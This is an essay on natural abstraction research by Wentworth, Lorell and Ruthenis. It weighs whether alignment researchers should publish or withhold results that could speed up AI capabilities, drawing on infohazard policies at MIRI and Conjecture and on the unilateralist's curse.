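Alignment researchers can use automated mathematics as well. In *Research Agenda* (2025), the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis sets out a related programme to design a process that compresses data about the world into a model written in symbols that people can read. He optimistically estimates that this will take three to five years, including a larger engineering effort that may be needed to put the theory into practice.

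In a footnote, Ruthenis adds that if AI advances quickly, his agenda should too. Once he has fully formalised it, mathematical AIs could cut years of remaining research "down to ~zero", and he thinks such AIs are likely to arrive before any that could kill everyone. He didn't expect progress to be that fast and doesn't rely on it, though he considers it a serious possibility. The proofs of late 2026 make the mathematical part of this scenario much more plausible than it was when he wrote.

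The other half is formalising the problem. Ruthenis divides it into three parts and considers the theory well developed for only one, learning an abstraction from many examples of the same structure. He understands informally how a system might recognise a familiar abstraction in a new place, but has not yet formalised it. He has only preliminary ideas about how to sort raw data into suitable sets of examples. A mathematical AI could start on the first part now, but someone would have to formulate the other two before it could prove anything about them.

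Wentworth is more doubtful about handing alignment research to AI. He compares the people who would do this to a client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink. A better expert would not help much, because the client doesn't understand what to ask for. *The Plan − 2025 Update* repeats the point and adds that people need enough understanding to tell real progress from "slop".

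Developers have an advantage in using the same AI tools because their results are easier to check. A developer who asks an AI for a better training objective can run it and see whether the scores improve, but an alignment researcher who asks for a way to read a model's concepts may get one that looks right and fails only when the stakes are high. Until alignment researchers have tests as reliable as the developers' scores, automated research will probably speed up the capabilities uses of a theory more than the alignment uses.

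## How have natural abstraction researchers decided what to publish?

Natural abstraction researchers have published most of their theory, including lists of the problems they can't yet solve. They have been more cautious about sharing ideas that could lead directly to a stronger learning algorithm. Wentworth and Ruthenis have both discussed this choice in forum threads. Wentworth worried in 2023 that his results might be dangerous to share, then shared them over the next two years. Ruthenis decided from the start to post his theory but share the most powerful algorithms only with people he trusts.

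### Wentworth's worry

In October 2023, Wentworth was applying for money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker that supports work on AI risk. Oliver Habryka, who was evaluating the application, suggested that they hold a public dialogue on the forum LessWrong so that other people could learn about the research too. Lorell joined them, mostly to observe.

*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* gives the central theorem in words, though not its proof, before anyone mentions the risks of sharing. Habryka opens with a rough guess at what the research is about, and Wentworth replies with his main result of the past few months. When Habryka asks for the conditions, Wentworth names both, mediation and redundancy, and adds that the result is robust to approximation. Habryka wants a rough outline of the proof but moves on to broader questions.

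Habryka then asked why Wentworth was thinking about building products instead of writing up his proofs. Wentworth answered that almost nobody had usefully built on his earlier posts, though he thought the newest results were nicer and might do better. He also worried that the work is "dangerous to share in exactly the worlds where it's most useful".

Publishing work on natural latents does little harm or good if the idea is a dead end. If the idea is right, publishing helps alignment researchers, but also anyone else who can use a correct account of concepts. Wentworth's posts had apparently done no damage by 2023, but they had also had almost no effect of any kind, so they are weak evidence about what a successful theory would do.

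Wentworth didn't say what the danger was. He probably meant faster progress in capabilities, but this is an inference, based mainly on a comment he had written a year earlier. A reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* had asked how long he thought it would take to reach human-level AI. He replied that deep learning was probably one advance on the scale of the transformer away, and that he expected this advance to be quite a bit harder than the transformer had been. He declined to explain why, because describing the technical obstacles could help people overcome them sooner.

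In that case, Wentworth definitely withheld his opinion about the obstacles facing deep learning in general because it might speed up capabilities. He didn't say whether any of those obstacles had to do with abstraction.

### Does publishing improve the research?

Habryka replied that publishing an argument attracts other researchers and also makes the writer more likely to be right. He didn't consider this decisive, since people can reach justified beliefs in private, but he thought they rarely do in this area of research.

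Wentworth agreed in principle, but said that fewer than half a dozen people had ever usefully identified technical problems in his work. He often found mistakes himself while writing up a result, but he thought he could get that benefit in other ways. Habryka thought six people sounded like a decent number, and wasn't sure that quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more.

Habryka seems to have the stronger argument here. The failed proof in Wentworth's earlier work shows that serious errors get into the theory, and a few readers who can find them are valuable. Wentworth could have kept most of this benefit by sharing drafts privately with the same people, but he would have had to know beforehand who they were. A public post can also reach useful critics he has never heard of.

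The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was surprised that Habryka was urging publication while Wentworth wanted to hold back, because this community had worried for years about people publishing things they shouldn't. Mowshowitz thought Wentworth's alternative test, building something that nobody else could build, was if anything too strict. He also thought the field needed ways to support deep, private work.

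He also read the exchange as a request for regular explanations in return for funding. Wentworth corrected him, saying they were discussing how Wentworth and Lorell could make sure they hadn't lost contact with reality, not the conditions for the grant. Wentworth's position was therefore more demanding than simple secrecy, because he wanted outside evidence about whether the theory worked and hoped to get it without relying on people who read his proofs.

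### Testing the theory with products

Wentworth proposed selling a product instead. He reasoned that if the theory were right, even a crude product based on it should do things that no existing product could, and customers would provide a clearer signal than forum comments. Habryka asked whether he meant something like the interactive web pages that Chris Olah's interpretability team released with its research, or a real start-up. Wentworth said his plan was somewhere in between. He thought making money would be very useful feedback, but he and Lorell didn't want to reorganise their lives around a company.

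One reader guessed that the product would be an algorithm for finding abstractions in some domain where good abstractions are useful. If so, it would contain a narrow version of the theory's most ambitious outcome, which is also the outcome most directly relevant to AI capabilities. Wentworth didn't confirm or reject the guess in the thread.

Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who had worked at a start-up, said that in his experience it is hard to build products and do science at the same time. He would have been more optimistic if one member of the team had known both the theory and the business of making products. He also asked how Wentworth and Lorell could release a product while keeping their ideas private, since they would need to earn users' trust while revealing as little as possible about how the product worked. Wentworth did not answer this either.

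Wentworth's comments on the 2023 version of *The Plan* suggest that he did not expect the methods to stay private. When a reader asked how his research would reach the companies that build AI, he described a successful outcome in which he and Lorell release a product that controls an image generator or language model by changing its internals directly. It works much better than prompting, and customers love it. The leading companies then offer to buy the business and try to reverse-engineer its methods. If he and Lorell instead published the methods, he expected companies to adopt them widely "within weeks".

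This is hard to reconcile with the worry he had expressed in the dialogue. If a product succeeded, the best-equipped AI developers in the world would try to copy it, so it would at best delay the spread of the theory until they managed to. The theory would stay hidden if the product failed, but secrecy hardly matters in that case.

Perhaps Wentworth thought the spread would be good on balance. In the same comment, he describes alignment as a bottleneck to the economic value of neural networks, so a company that could do it much better would have a very large market. He treats this as the way to get alignment methods adopted. But commercial value can also count against a method, as in the dispute over human feedback. Making a model easier to control also makes it worth more, and some of the extra revenue may pay for stronger models. Wentworth doesn't discuss that possibility in the comment.

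He told the same reader that people who want a large counterfactual effect must pursue something important that the rest of the world would not do without them. If that describes his own research, the same reasoning applies to any harm from it. A theory that nobody else would have found for ten years could advance alignment by ten years, but any spillover into capabilities would also come ten years earlier.

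Like the image editor, the work on fluid mechanics had a commercial goal. Wentworth hoped that a simulator based on the theory would make existing ones obsolete. Neither project led to a product that anyone could copy, so market results never settled any of this.

### What Wentworth published afterwards

While the product plan stalled, Wentworth and Lorell published steadily. By the end of 2023, they had posted the mathematics of natural latents. The 2023 version of *The Plan* describes the framework as the year's most legible progress and notes that, unlike their earlier work, it applies to any probabilistic model. Over the following months, they extended it to an idealised learner that considers every possible program. Their 2025 paper, *Natural Latents*, gives the full proofs.

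They also posted their method for calculating natural latents by resampling. It is the closest thing to an algorithm for extracting abstractions that they are known to have published, though nobody can yet apply it to realistic data.

In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth also lists the main unsolved problems on the physical side of his theory. They include representation and sampling, the two problems whose solutions would probably help capabilities most. In 2022, by contrast, he refused to list the hurdles between deep learning and human-level AI because a list might help people clear them.

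These decisions may be consistent. The 2022 list would have covered AI as a whole and been useful to many companies, while the 2025 list covers an obscure theory that few people know how to extend. Publishing a problem also reveals less than publishing a solution. But Wentworth did not make this argument. He does not discuss withholding in the 2023 or 2025 post, and the claim that representation and sampling matter most for capabilities is an inference that he may not share.

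Two plans he described elsewhere would require publication, which may be why he chose to publish. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he said that plans should depend only on what the planner can do alone and on what other people will predictably do anyway. As an example, he imagined writing a paper on natural abstractions that would tempt some complex-systems theorists to develop the theory further. He also expected large AI companies to drift with whatever ideas were popular, and thought he could slightly influence that drift by publicizing that useful lines of alignment research were converging.

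By the end of 2024, John Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on an approach, and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves. That weakened one reason to publish, but they continued. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that their results seemed too far from practical use to be dangerous, and that they wanted feedback more after failing to get it from the products.

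The published record also can't show what they kept back. At the end of 2024, Wentworth mentioned a few results that they hadn't yet written up, including some improvements to the theory of natural latents, but he gave no safety reason for the delay. Researchers often leave work unpublished because writing it up takes time. Scott Garrabrant, who by Wentworth's account had converged on roughly the same problem, hadn't published much about it by the end of 2022, and Wentworth didn't say why. So neither a gap in the literature nor a long list of publications is good evidence of whether a researcher is keeping results secret.

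### Ruthenis's plan to compress the world

Ruthenis is trying to build something closer to the most ambitious version of the theory. He doubts that researchers will fully align a general AI in time. *Research Agenda* instead proposes building a model of the world that people can read, without attaching an agent that has goals. If the model were powerful enough, people could search it for the knowledge they need to escape the danger, such as a complete method for interpreting neural networks or a way to make adults more intelligent.

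Ruthenis's method is compression. The shortest exact description of a large and varied dataset would state each shared regularity once and refer back to it. He argues that the resulting hierarchy of concepts is the same one that a good world-model should contain. A program that compressed a huge collection of text well enough would therefore have to identify much of what the text is about.

To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure the length of a description in a language people already know, such as Python. An unfamiliar language might suit the universe better, but the compressor would then have to define that language in Python. Defining it through a neural network would make the description much longer, because every parameter would count towards the total. He expects the shortest definition to be a chain of simple steps, each of which a person could follow.

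He also argues that readability would cost little. A program in any other general-purpose language can be turned into a Python program by adding an interpreter, so for any data x

shortest length in Python ≤ shortest length in the other language + c

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. If the interpreter takes a million bits and the world-model a trillion, the Python version is longer by at most one part in a million. But the inequality limits only the length of the program. It doesn't show that anyone could find the program in a reasonable time, which is the hard part of learning. It doesn't guarantee that the shortest program would be easy to read, either.

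Ruthenis divides the project into three problems.

To learn abstractions, the compressor must take many examples of the same kind of system and work out the high-level description that the system's parts have in common, such as the cell that molecules make up or the nation that people make up. Ruthenis thinks this means splitting the information in every group of variables into three kinds. Redundant information is available from several variables, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from a combination. For example, whether two coin flips match is synergistic information, because you need to see both flips to know. This theory would be broader than natural latents, which describe a form of redundancy. It would also need shortcuts, because even twenty variables form more than a million groups.

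The same concept can apply to different data at different times. The main example in Ruthenis's *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* is the glider in the Game of Life, a small pattern that travels across the grid and so doesn't correspond to any fixed set of cells. The front page of a news site also describes different parts of the world each day, and the idea of selection pressure applies to animals, companies and machine-learning models. To recognise a known concept in new data, the compressor would have to try different transformations of the data until one looked simple in terms of the concepts it already knew.

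To learn an abstraction, the compressor needs a set of examples of the same thing, but it has to know some abstractions already to recognise that they are examples of the same thing. To get started, it needs a way to divide raw data into suitable sets automatically.

A system that solved all three problems would take in raw data and produce a compact model of whatever generated it. That would be an algorithm for extracting abstractions directly from the environment, the most ambitious of the three degrees of success.

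### Why a good compressor is a good learner

Compression is closely related to prediction. A program that gives a piece of data the probability P(x) can store it in about

length = −log₂ P(x) bits

An outcome with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and an outcome with a probability of one eighth takes three. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the text's total encoded length is the sum of −log₂ P(next token | earlier tokens). Developers minimise the average of this quantity when they train a language model to predict the next token. If a compressor stored text in less space than any existing model could, it would therefore also predict that text better.

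A compressor can shrink the data from the twenty sensors by finding their hidden cause. Storing 1,000 sets of readings directly takes 20,000 bits. A compressor that has discovered the machine can use one bit per set for the machine's state and about 0.47 bits per sensor for whether that sensor is wrong, or 10.4 bits per set. Describing the 41 parameters adds perhaps 200 bits, for a total of about 10,600. In cutting the file nearly in half, the compressor has learned that the machine exists and how reliable each sensor is.

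Most of the remaining bits record individual sensor errors that nobody would care about. So exact compression can waste effort on noise, and a compressor that saves a little more space may not capture anything more important. But a method that reliably found the hidden causes in varied real-world data, using a reasonable amount of computation, would be a major advance in machine learning, whatever its inventor intended.

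The main uncertainty is whether such a method can be made efficient. Ruthenis points to humans, who build structured models of the world with reasonable resources. His main guess is that existing tools for machine learning and program search would be enough once the theory was complete. He has since acknowledged that the project might instead need a new learning paradigm, an insight as large as deep learning. If he found one, it could advance AI capabilities much more than anything that has come from natural latents so far.

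### What Ruthenis keeps private

Ruthenis recognised this risk from the start. *Research Agenda* offers readers between $5 and $100, from a pool of $500, for useful criticism or information. In a footnote, he asks them to send privately anything that could be dangerous to spread, such as specific ideas about powerful compression algorithms, which he calls "obviously dual-use". At least one reader offered to continue the discussion in private for this reason.

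A sympathetic commenter on the post described the project as training the world's most powerful autoencoder. An autoencoder compresses data into a small summary and then reconstructs the data from it, and in this project people would also have to be able to decode the summary. The commenter mainly worried that this would advance machine learning in general. Someone could then combine the world-model with reinforcement learning.

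The combination would be simple in outline. A planner would propose several actions, use the world-model to predict the results of each, and choose the action whose predicted results scored best. Developers already have planners and ways to define rewards, as MuZero shows. They could therefore use a much better world-model to build a much more capable agent, even if the world-model's inventor had deliberately not built one.

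Ruthenis agreed and said that detailed sketches of such algorithms shouldn't be published. The commenter asked how he would prevent misuse, since developers had quickly combined transformers with reinforcement learning. He answered that he would share the dangerous parts only with specific people who understood the risk, could avoid talking about it in public and would contribute something useful. He added that companies manage to keep commercial secrets, and that this would be similar but with higher stakes.

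The commenter was not reassured. He or she replied that people in AI are notoriously bad at this, and that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have made similar promises when starting out. Ruthenis said he was painfully aware of these precedents but didn't describe any further safeguard, so his policy relies almost entirely on choosing the right people.

He has other precautions against accidents with his own system. He could train it only on data about a particular subject, such as biology or physics, and leave out data about agents. He would also want strong assurances that the compression process itself could not become dangerous, and says he may curtail the project if he can't get them. These precautions would not restrain someone else who obtained the algorithm, trained it on everything and added a planner, and secrecy is the only protection he describes against that.

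### Byrnes's conditional approval

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain's learning algorithms might lead to human-level AI, objected to the plan itself. He doubted anyone could get a very good world-model without an agent. One could learn practically endless things about the world. For example, someone who cared enough about wrinkled wool shirts could find out whether the wrinkles depended on what the sheep had eaten. Byrnes thinks only something with wants of its own can decide what is worth learning.

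Ruthenis replied that people could make that decision by choosing the training data. A good world-model also doesn't need to store every possible idea. People can imagine a triangular lightbulb when they need to, because they already have the concepts of a triangle and a lightbulb. A human operator could combine the model's concepts in the same way to design an invention.

If Byrnes is right, the agenda becomes riskier. Ruthenis would have to accept a weaker model or build some form of agency into the system, and adding agency would make his tool much more like the AI systems he wants to avoid. Even if Ruthenis is right and the tool itself is safer, other people could still use the algorithm to build agents.

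Byrnes also noted that he often begs people to stop trying to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the part of the brain that he thinks does most of its learning about the world, and that a successful version of Ruthenis's agenda would end up somewhere similar. He would be "grudgingly OK with" a very worried researcher reverse-engineering the neocortex if they really had good judgment about what to share. They would have to keep the results secret except where there was a great argument that sharing them would help make AI safe.

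Ruthenis thanked Byrnes for the vote of confidence. Byrnes replied that his sentence was conditional and that he hadn't said whether Ruthenis met the condition. He hoped they both had good judgment, but said it was hard to know. The joke reflects a real weakness in the policy. Outsiders can't see secret results, so they can't easily assess whether a researcher is making good decisions about them.

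Byrnes asked Ruthenis how he would use a powerful world-model to protect humanity, and offered to discuss it by email or private message. The benefit of the whole project depends on this question, but Ruthenis accepted the offer, so his answer isn't in the thread.

### What each of them gives up

The drawback of Ruthenis's caution was most visible in an exchange with a commenter who works on program induction, the search for programs that explain a set of data. The commenter thought that achieving the agenda's goal would roughly amount to a revolution in that field. Its researchers had used neural networks and hierarchical concepts for years, and the commenter couldn't see what advantage Ruthenis had over them. The commenter also asked whether natural abstraction research had produced any practical algorithms or was close to doing so.

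Ruthenis called this a good prompt and started to consider all his reasons for optimism. Then he decided that explaining his advantage in public might not be a great idea, and promised to answer by private message. He suggested that the commenter post afterwards about how convincing the answer was, so that other readers would know at least that much. The thread contains no such post.

He suggested a sensible compromise, in which an expert reads the private argument and publishes only a verdict. But this depends on the expert having time to report back, and on readers trusting someone who can't show the evidence. Without a verdict, readers have a well-informed objection with no reply, and they can't tell whether Ruthenis has a dangerous insight or has overlooked something that program-induction researchers learned long ago.

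Wentworth has published his theorems, so outsiders can examine them, and some have concluded that they amount to very little. One reader of the dialogue complained that the work seemed to stay at the level of random variables and causal diagrams, and wanted to see it identify the concepts inside a real language model. Publishing also gave any interested developer a full description of natural latents. Wentworth lacks the practical feedback that his products were supposed to provide.

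The two men's policies have differed little in practice. Both have published definitions, theorems and open problems. Ruthenis also publishes a lot, and he followed his agenda with four detailed posts in September 2025, one on each of the three problems and one on the philosophical background. Wentworth is not known to have withheld an efficient algorithm for extracting abstractions, but only Ruthenis has said in advance what he would do with one.

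That dividing line may not hold, though. Ruthenis expects that once he has the right definitions of redundant, unique and synergistic information, ordinary machine learning will be able to learn abstractions straightforwardly. If so, publishing the definitions would reveal most of the algorithm. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, the first of his detailed posts, he already asks publicly which algorithms could search for the shortest description of a universe's history, although a complete answer would be what he wants to keep private.

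Ruthenis may have to make that decision soon. He has estimated a 50% chance of having the theory he needs by the end of 2027, and an 80% chance by the end of 2028. There is no outside measure of progress to check these estimates against.

AI systems that check and write proofs could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy for Ruthenis by finding mathematical mistakes without a public post. He hopes to give a formal version of his theory to mathematical AIs, but the strongest of those belong to the leading developers. Unless he can run a good enough model on his own computers, he would be sending the theory to the companies most able to build on it.

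## When does withholding a result reduce the risk?

Withholding a result reduces the risk when it delays developers more than it delays alignment research. The two delays are hard to compare, because outside criticism is most useful early, when nobody can tell which results will matter to developers. For a theory of abstraction, the best compromise is probably to publish the theorems that describe natural summaries and hold back an efficient algorithm for finding them, at least at first. But developers might already get most of what they need from the theorems.

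### What a published idea can give away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or general, like the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission. Once a capable team has the general idea, it may be able to work out the details itself. Even drawing attention to something already public can be hazardous, because a person looking for ways to do harm would otherwise have a huge number of possibilities to search through.

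A theorem about natural latents is a general idea, whereas the code for an efficient abstraction-finding algorithm would be specific information, like a blueprint. Developers can use the theorem to decide where to look even if its discoverers never release an algorithm.

One reason is that the theorem defines the goal, so a developer who knows its two natural-latent conditions can automatically score candidate algorithms on artificial data, such as data from the twenty sensors. The developer still has to invent the algorithm but can test many candidates much more easily.

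A theorem can also reduce the number of theories a developer needs to test. Suppose there are 200 theories of representation, only one of which leads to a large improvement, and a developer can test 20 a year. In random order, finding the right one would take about five years on average. If an impressive theorem puts that theory on a shortlist of ten, the average falls to about three months. Keeping the algorithm secret would not restore the longer wait.

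Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. If researchers publish every step of a theory for years and then stop, an attentive developer might guess that they have found something. A pause reveals less if the researchers routinely leave some of their work unpublished.

The two conditions have been public since 2023, so the remaining decisions are about whether to withhold later results. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information's benefits outweigh its harms. He also notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

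### How much should researchers keep closed?

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues for keeping some research private. He supports interpretability research and guesses that it is not yet close to significantly improving capabilities. But he expects researchers to come across serious capabilities improvements before they understand AI well enough to make it safe, and he thinks they will have to start working in private before then. He would like to see a network of people from different organisations who promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities, and who share freely with one another.

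Soares accepts that withholding results slows research and would hinder the growth of a young field. He also considers it much more important to withhold research that directly improves capabilities. His advice is therefore mainly about when to stop publishing, and it depends on researchers noticing when they have reached that point. This would be especially hard in a mathematical theory, where a dangerous theorem might look like all the earlier ones until someone finds an algorithm that uses it.

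Tamsin Leake, another alignment researcher, asks people to stop posting ideas or results about AI in public now, and to share them only with alignment researchers they trust. Far more people are trying to build very powerful AI than to align it, and they have far more money, so Leake expects almost any insight to help capabilities more than alignment. On this view, a result should be published only if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Leake acknowledges that there is no good system for sharing research privately, and suggests that people keep their ideas to themselves.

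A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same fact. The commenter argues that because far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, a published result helps interpretability much more in relative terms. For example, a result worth one ordinary paper to each field would add 1% to the yearly output of a field that produces 100 papers, but only 0.01% if the field produces 10,000.

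The commenter's argument holds for a modest result that is about equally useful to both fields, while Leake's holds for a result that thousands of developers could build on at once, because then their numbers matter. The existing theorems about natural latents are a large part of a tiny field's output and have not visibly helped any developer. Publishing them therefore seems to have been reasonable even by Leake's standard, but publishing an efficient extraction algorithm might not be.

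In the post that the commenter was answering, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan recommend judging each result separately. According to a comment in *Interpretability externalities case study*, they did so partly because H3, the architecture inspired by induction heads, had worried safety researchers. They would first send results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. They consider foundational insights riskier than methods for detecting something inside a network, because such insights can change how developers design and train networks.

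Hobbhahn and Chan also warn against relying on a record of harmless publications. A few results have most of the impact, so five minor publications that did no harm are weak evidence that a major one would be safe. The harmless record of natural latents is weak evidence of safety for the same reason.

A second commenter on their post doubted that anyone could sort results this way, because understanding a network makes it easier both to align and to improve, just as the same quantum mechanics applies to reactors and bombs. The commenter expected that people would learn which use an insight had helped more only years after its publication. This problem is serious for a theory of representation, which has both uses, but less serious for fast sampling, so some sorting may still be possible.

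### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that people could align, and it found it hard to predict whether success would also speed up capabilities.

MIRI illustrated the uncertainty with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 9, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method guarantees that errors stay within known limits, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. MIRI would have wanted to publish results like this as widely as possible. It was much less sure about results like probability theory, which can't classify pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning.

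The translation theorem for natural latents provides a guarantee, as interval arithmetic does. But the definitions it uses could also inspire a training objective, as probability theory inspired learning algorithms. The proof doesn't show which use will matter more.

MIRI also thought secrecy would help its researchers think. Some of them had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not yet considered. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared. Habryka, by contrast, thinks publishing makes researchers more likely to be right. Both could be true, since privacy may help researchers come up with ideas and publishing may then help them find the bad ones. MIRI's evidence is researchers' own reports, which can't show whether the ideas were any better.

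MIRI expected that withholding results would make it harder to recruit and assess researchers and to raise money. It also expected to get less outside feedback, help other researchers less, and spend effort on keeping secrets. It still expected a significant net gain in speed.

That gain did not lead to the results MIRI wanted. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and said MIRI was scaling the work back. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left. In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

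MIRI had less trouble raising money than it had feared. In 2020, it received $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy and about $2 million from other donors, and decided it didn't need a formal fundraiser that winter. MIRI later said it received major support again in 2021. An organisation with an established reputation can apparently raise money for secret research, though a new researcher might not be able to.

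None of this shows that secrecy caused the failure, because most ambitious research fails anyway. But if the theory had a flaw, outside critics might have found it sooner. They might also have learned from the failure, but MIRI described it only in general terms, so other people could unknowingly repeat it. Secrecy probably had little benefit, because a project that didn't work probably contained little that developers could have used, though outsiders can't check this.

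### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, a London start-up founded in 2022 to work on alignment, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) classifies every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Private projects may be shared with certain groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, and public projects with anybody. A project that could conceivably improve capabilities starts out secret.

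Conjecture's list of things that staff should presume to be hazardous includes code that trains networks faster and "a new specific theory" that leads to techniques for doing so. It also includes Conjecture's own interest in a published technique for faster training, since knowledge of that interest could draw attention to the technique. Under these rules, Conjecture would probably have kept natural latents secret from the start if its staff had thought the theory could lead to a better training method.

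The reason for the lists is that secrets become harder to keep as more people know them. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is only 4%.

The rules also have drawbacks. Staff should ideally not know how many secret projects exist unless they need to, which makes it hard for them to judge the company's strategy. The chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to everything, and a commenter pointed out that he would have nobody to discuss the whole picture with. The same commenter expected the approval process to be slow. A private project can be published only if all its members agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approve. Conjecture was considering Wentworth as one of those outsiders. It also expected secrecy to be emotionally hard on its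 employees, because they mostly socialise with one another and like to talk about their work.

Four months later, in *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and that it knew of only one that had done so privately. The release of new AI systems showed no sign of slowing. Most of Conjecture's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment, and it had spent too long polishing what it published. It decided to publish faster and get more outside criticism, except on hazardous topics.

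The policy's drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. Conjecture can't show that the policy prevented any harm, and that would be difficult even if it had, because no dangerous technique appears when secrecy works, and none appears when there was no such technique to hide.

### When several groups hold the same secret

A decision to withhold works only if everyone who knows the result agrees. Suppose five groups independently find the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

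1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises in the example even though nobody is selfish or unusually careless, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic group. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one is badly wrong.

Withholding a result doesn't keep it secret if someone else works it out and publishes it, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Bostrom and colleagues write that only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked until the late 1970s, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was making the world more dangerous.

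The 41% figure assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same forum posts and rely on the same argument, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the risk will be closer to 10%. Few researchers currently work on a theory of abstraction, and with only two independent groups, the same calculation gives 19%. The risk would rise if AI systems allowed many more groups to reach the result.

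Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be more reluctant to act alone. In one version of their model, each agent estimates the value of an action with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Two agents get the best joint result if each acts only when its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. A researcher can apply this without knowing what the others think, but needs a rough idea of how many others there are.

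Groups can also withhold a beneficial result by mistake. If each of the five groups can block publication and has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the result harmful, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Conjecture's requirement that all members of a project agree has this weakness. In December 2023, Ruthenis proposed a norm with the same weakness, under which people shouldn't share something they learned only from other alignment researchers if it is dangerous according to someone else's view of AI risk. A commenter objected that this could give a veto to someone with no connection to the research.

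If publication requires a majority vote of the five groups, the chance of wrongly releasing a harmful result falls to about 0.9%, and so does the chance of wrongly suppressing a useful one. But the groups must know about one another and trust one another enough to hold a vote. Developers with a commercial interest in the result would have no reason to respect the vote.

### The options for a theory of abstraction

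The people who develop the theory have at least five options:

| Option | Effect on criticism and collaboration | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Nothing lost | None |
| Publish the description, keep the algorithm | Readers can check the theory but not the algorithm | However long it takes others to find an algorithm |
| Delay publication | Little outside help until release | At most the length of the delay |
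| Share within a closed group | Keeps known critics, loses unknown ones | Until a leak or an independent discovery |
| Release only tools | Users report problems, but nobody checks the proofs | Until someone copies the method |

Publishing everything makes sense while the theory is far from practical use, because the theory has few useful critics, withholding results could lose them, and there is little evidence that withholding would gain any time. The case for publishing weakens as the theory improves. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant imagined a tool that could explain an entire network and asked whether its inventor should release it. The reply was that publishing interpretability research is mainly useful for speeding up more of it, which matters much less once the problem is basically solved. The research would also be most valuable to developers at that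 point.

Publishing the description without the algorithm would still allow most of the criticism, because readers can check definitions and proofs without an algorithm. How long this delays developers depends on how hard it is to get from the description to the algorithm. They might need years if the algorithm requires a breakthrough in efficient sampling, but only months if Ruthenis is right that ordinary machine learning will be enough once the definitions are correct.

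A fixed delay is simpler, but its value falls if developers are likely to find the result themselves. Let q be the chance that no developer finds it in a given year. If any discovery comes at the end of a year, a five-year delay gains on average

1 + q + q² + q³ + q⁴ years

When developers have a 20% chance of finding the result each year, q is 0.8 and the gain is about 3.4 years. When they have a 50% chance, the gain is about 1.9 years, and withholding the result for the fifth year adds only about three weeks. Alignment researchers outside the project lose the full five years unless they also find the result. A short delay to look for dangerous uses is therefore easier to justify than a long one.

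A closed group like the one Soares proposes would let some alignment researchers use the result during the delay, but it would have to stay small. By Conjecture's calculation, a group of six people who are each 99% reliable has a 94% chance of keeping its secrets, but a group of 100 has a 37% chance. A small group would exclude newcomers and any critics its members had never heard of. It would also remove cautious people from the public discussion. One reader of Soares's post feared that this would leave the fastest progress to teams that like to share and assume that capable AI will automatically be safe.

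Such a group would also have to decide whether to admit safety researchers who work for AI developers. These researchers could apply the theory to the most advanced models, but their employers would benefit from any improvement in capabilities. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce insights useful for capabilities, while another thought the team was almost completely free to choose its research. A promise not to use the theory for capabilities is more credible if the second participant is right.

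Releasing only tools would attract help from the people who use them. 1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's post, argued that interpretability tools will improve as cars did, through thousands of small changes by users. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models relatively easily. But that is an argument for open software, which would also reveal the method. A tool that ran only on its inventors' computers would hide the method better, but developers would have to upload their models to use it, and the leading companies would probably refuse.

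If the inventors released a tool but withheld the theory behind it, the tool would be hard to trust. Without the proof that its concepts translate between minds, users could test it on familiar examples but would have to take the inventors' word for the rest. The tool could also still speed up capabilities, because its readings could help a developer find and fix a model's weaknesses.

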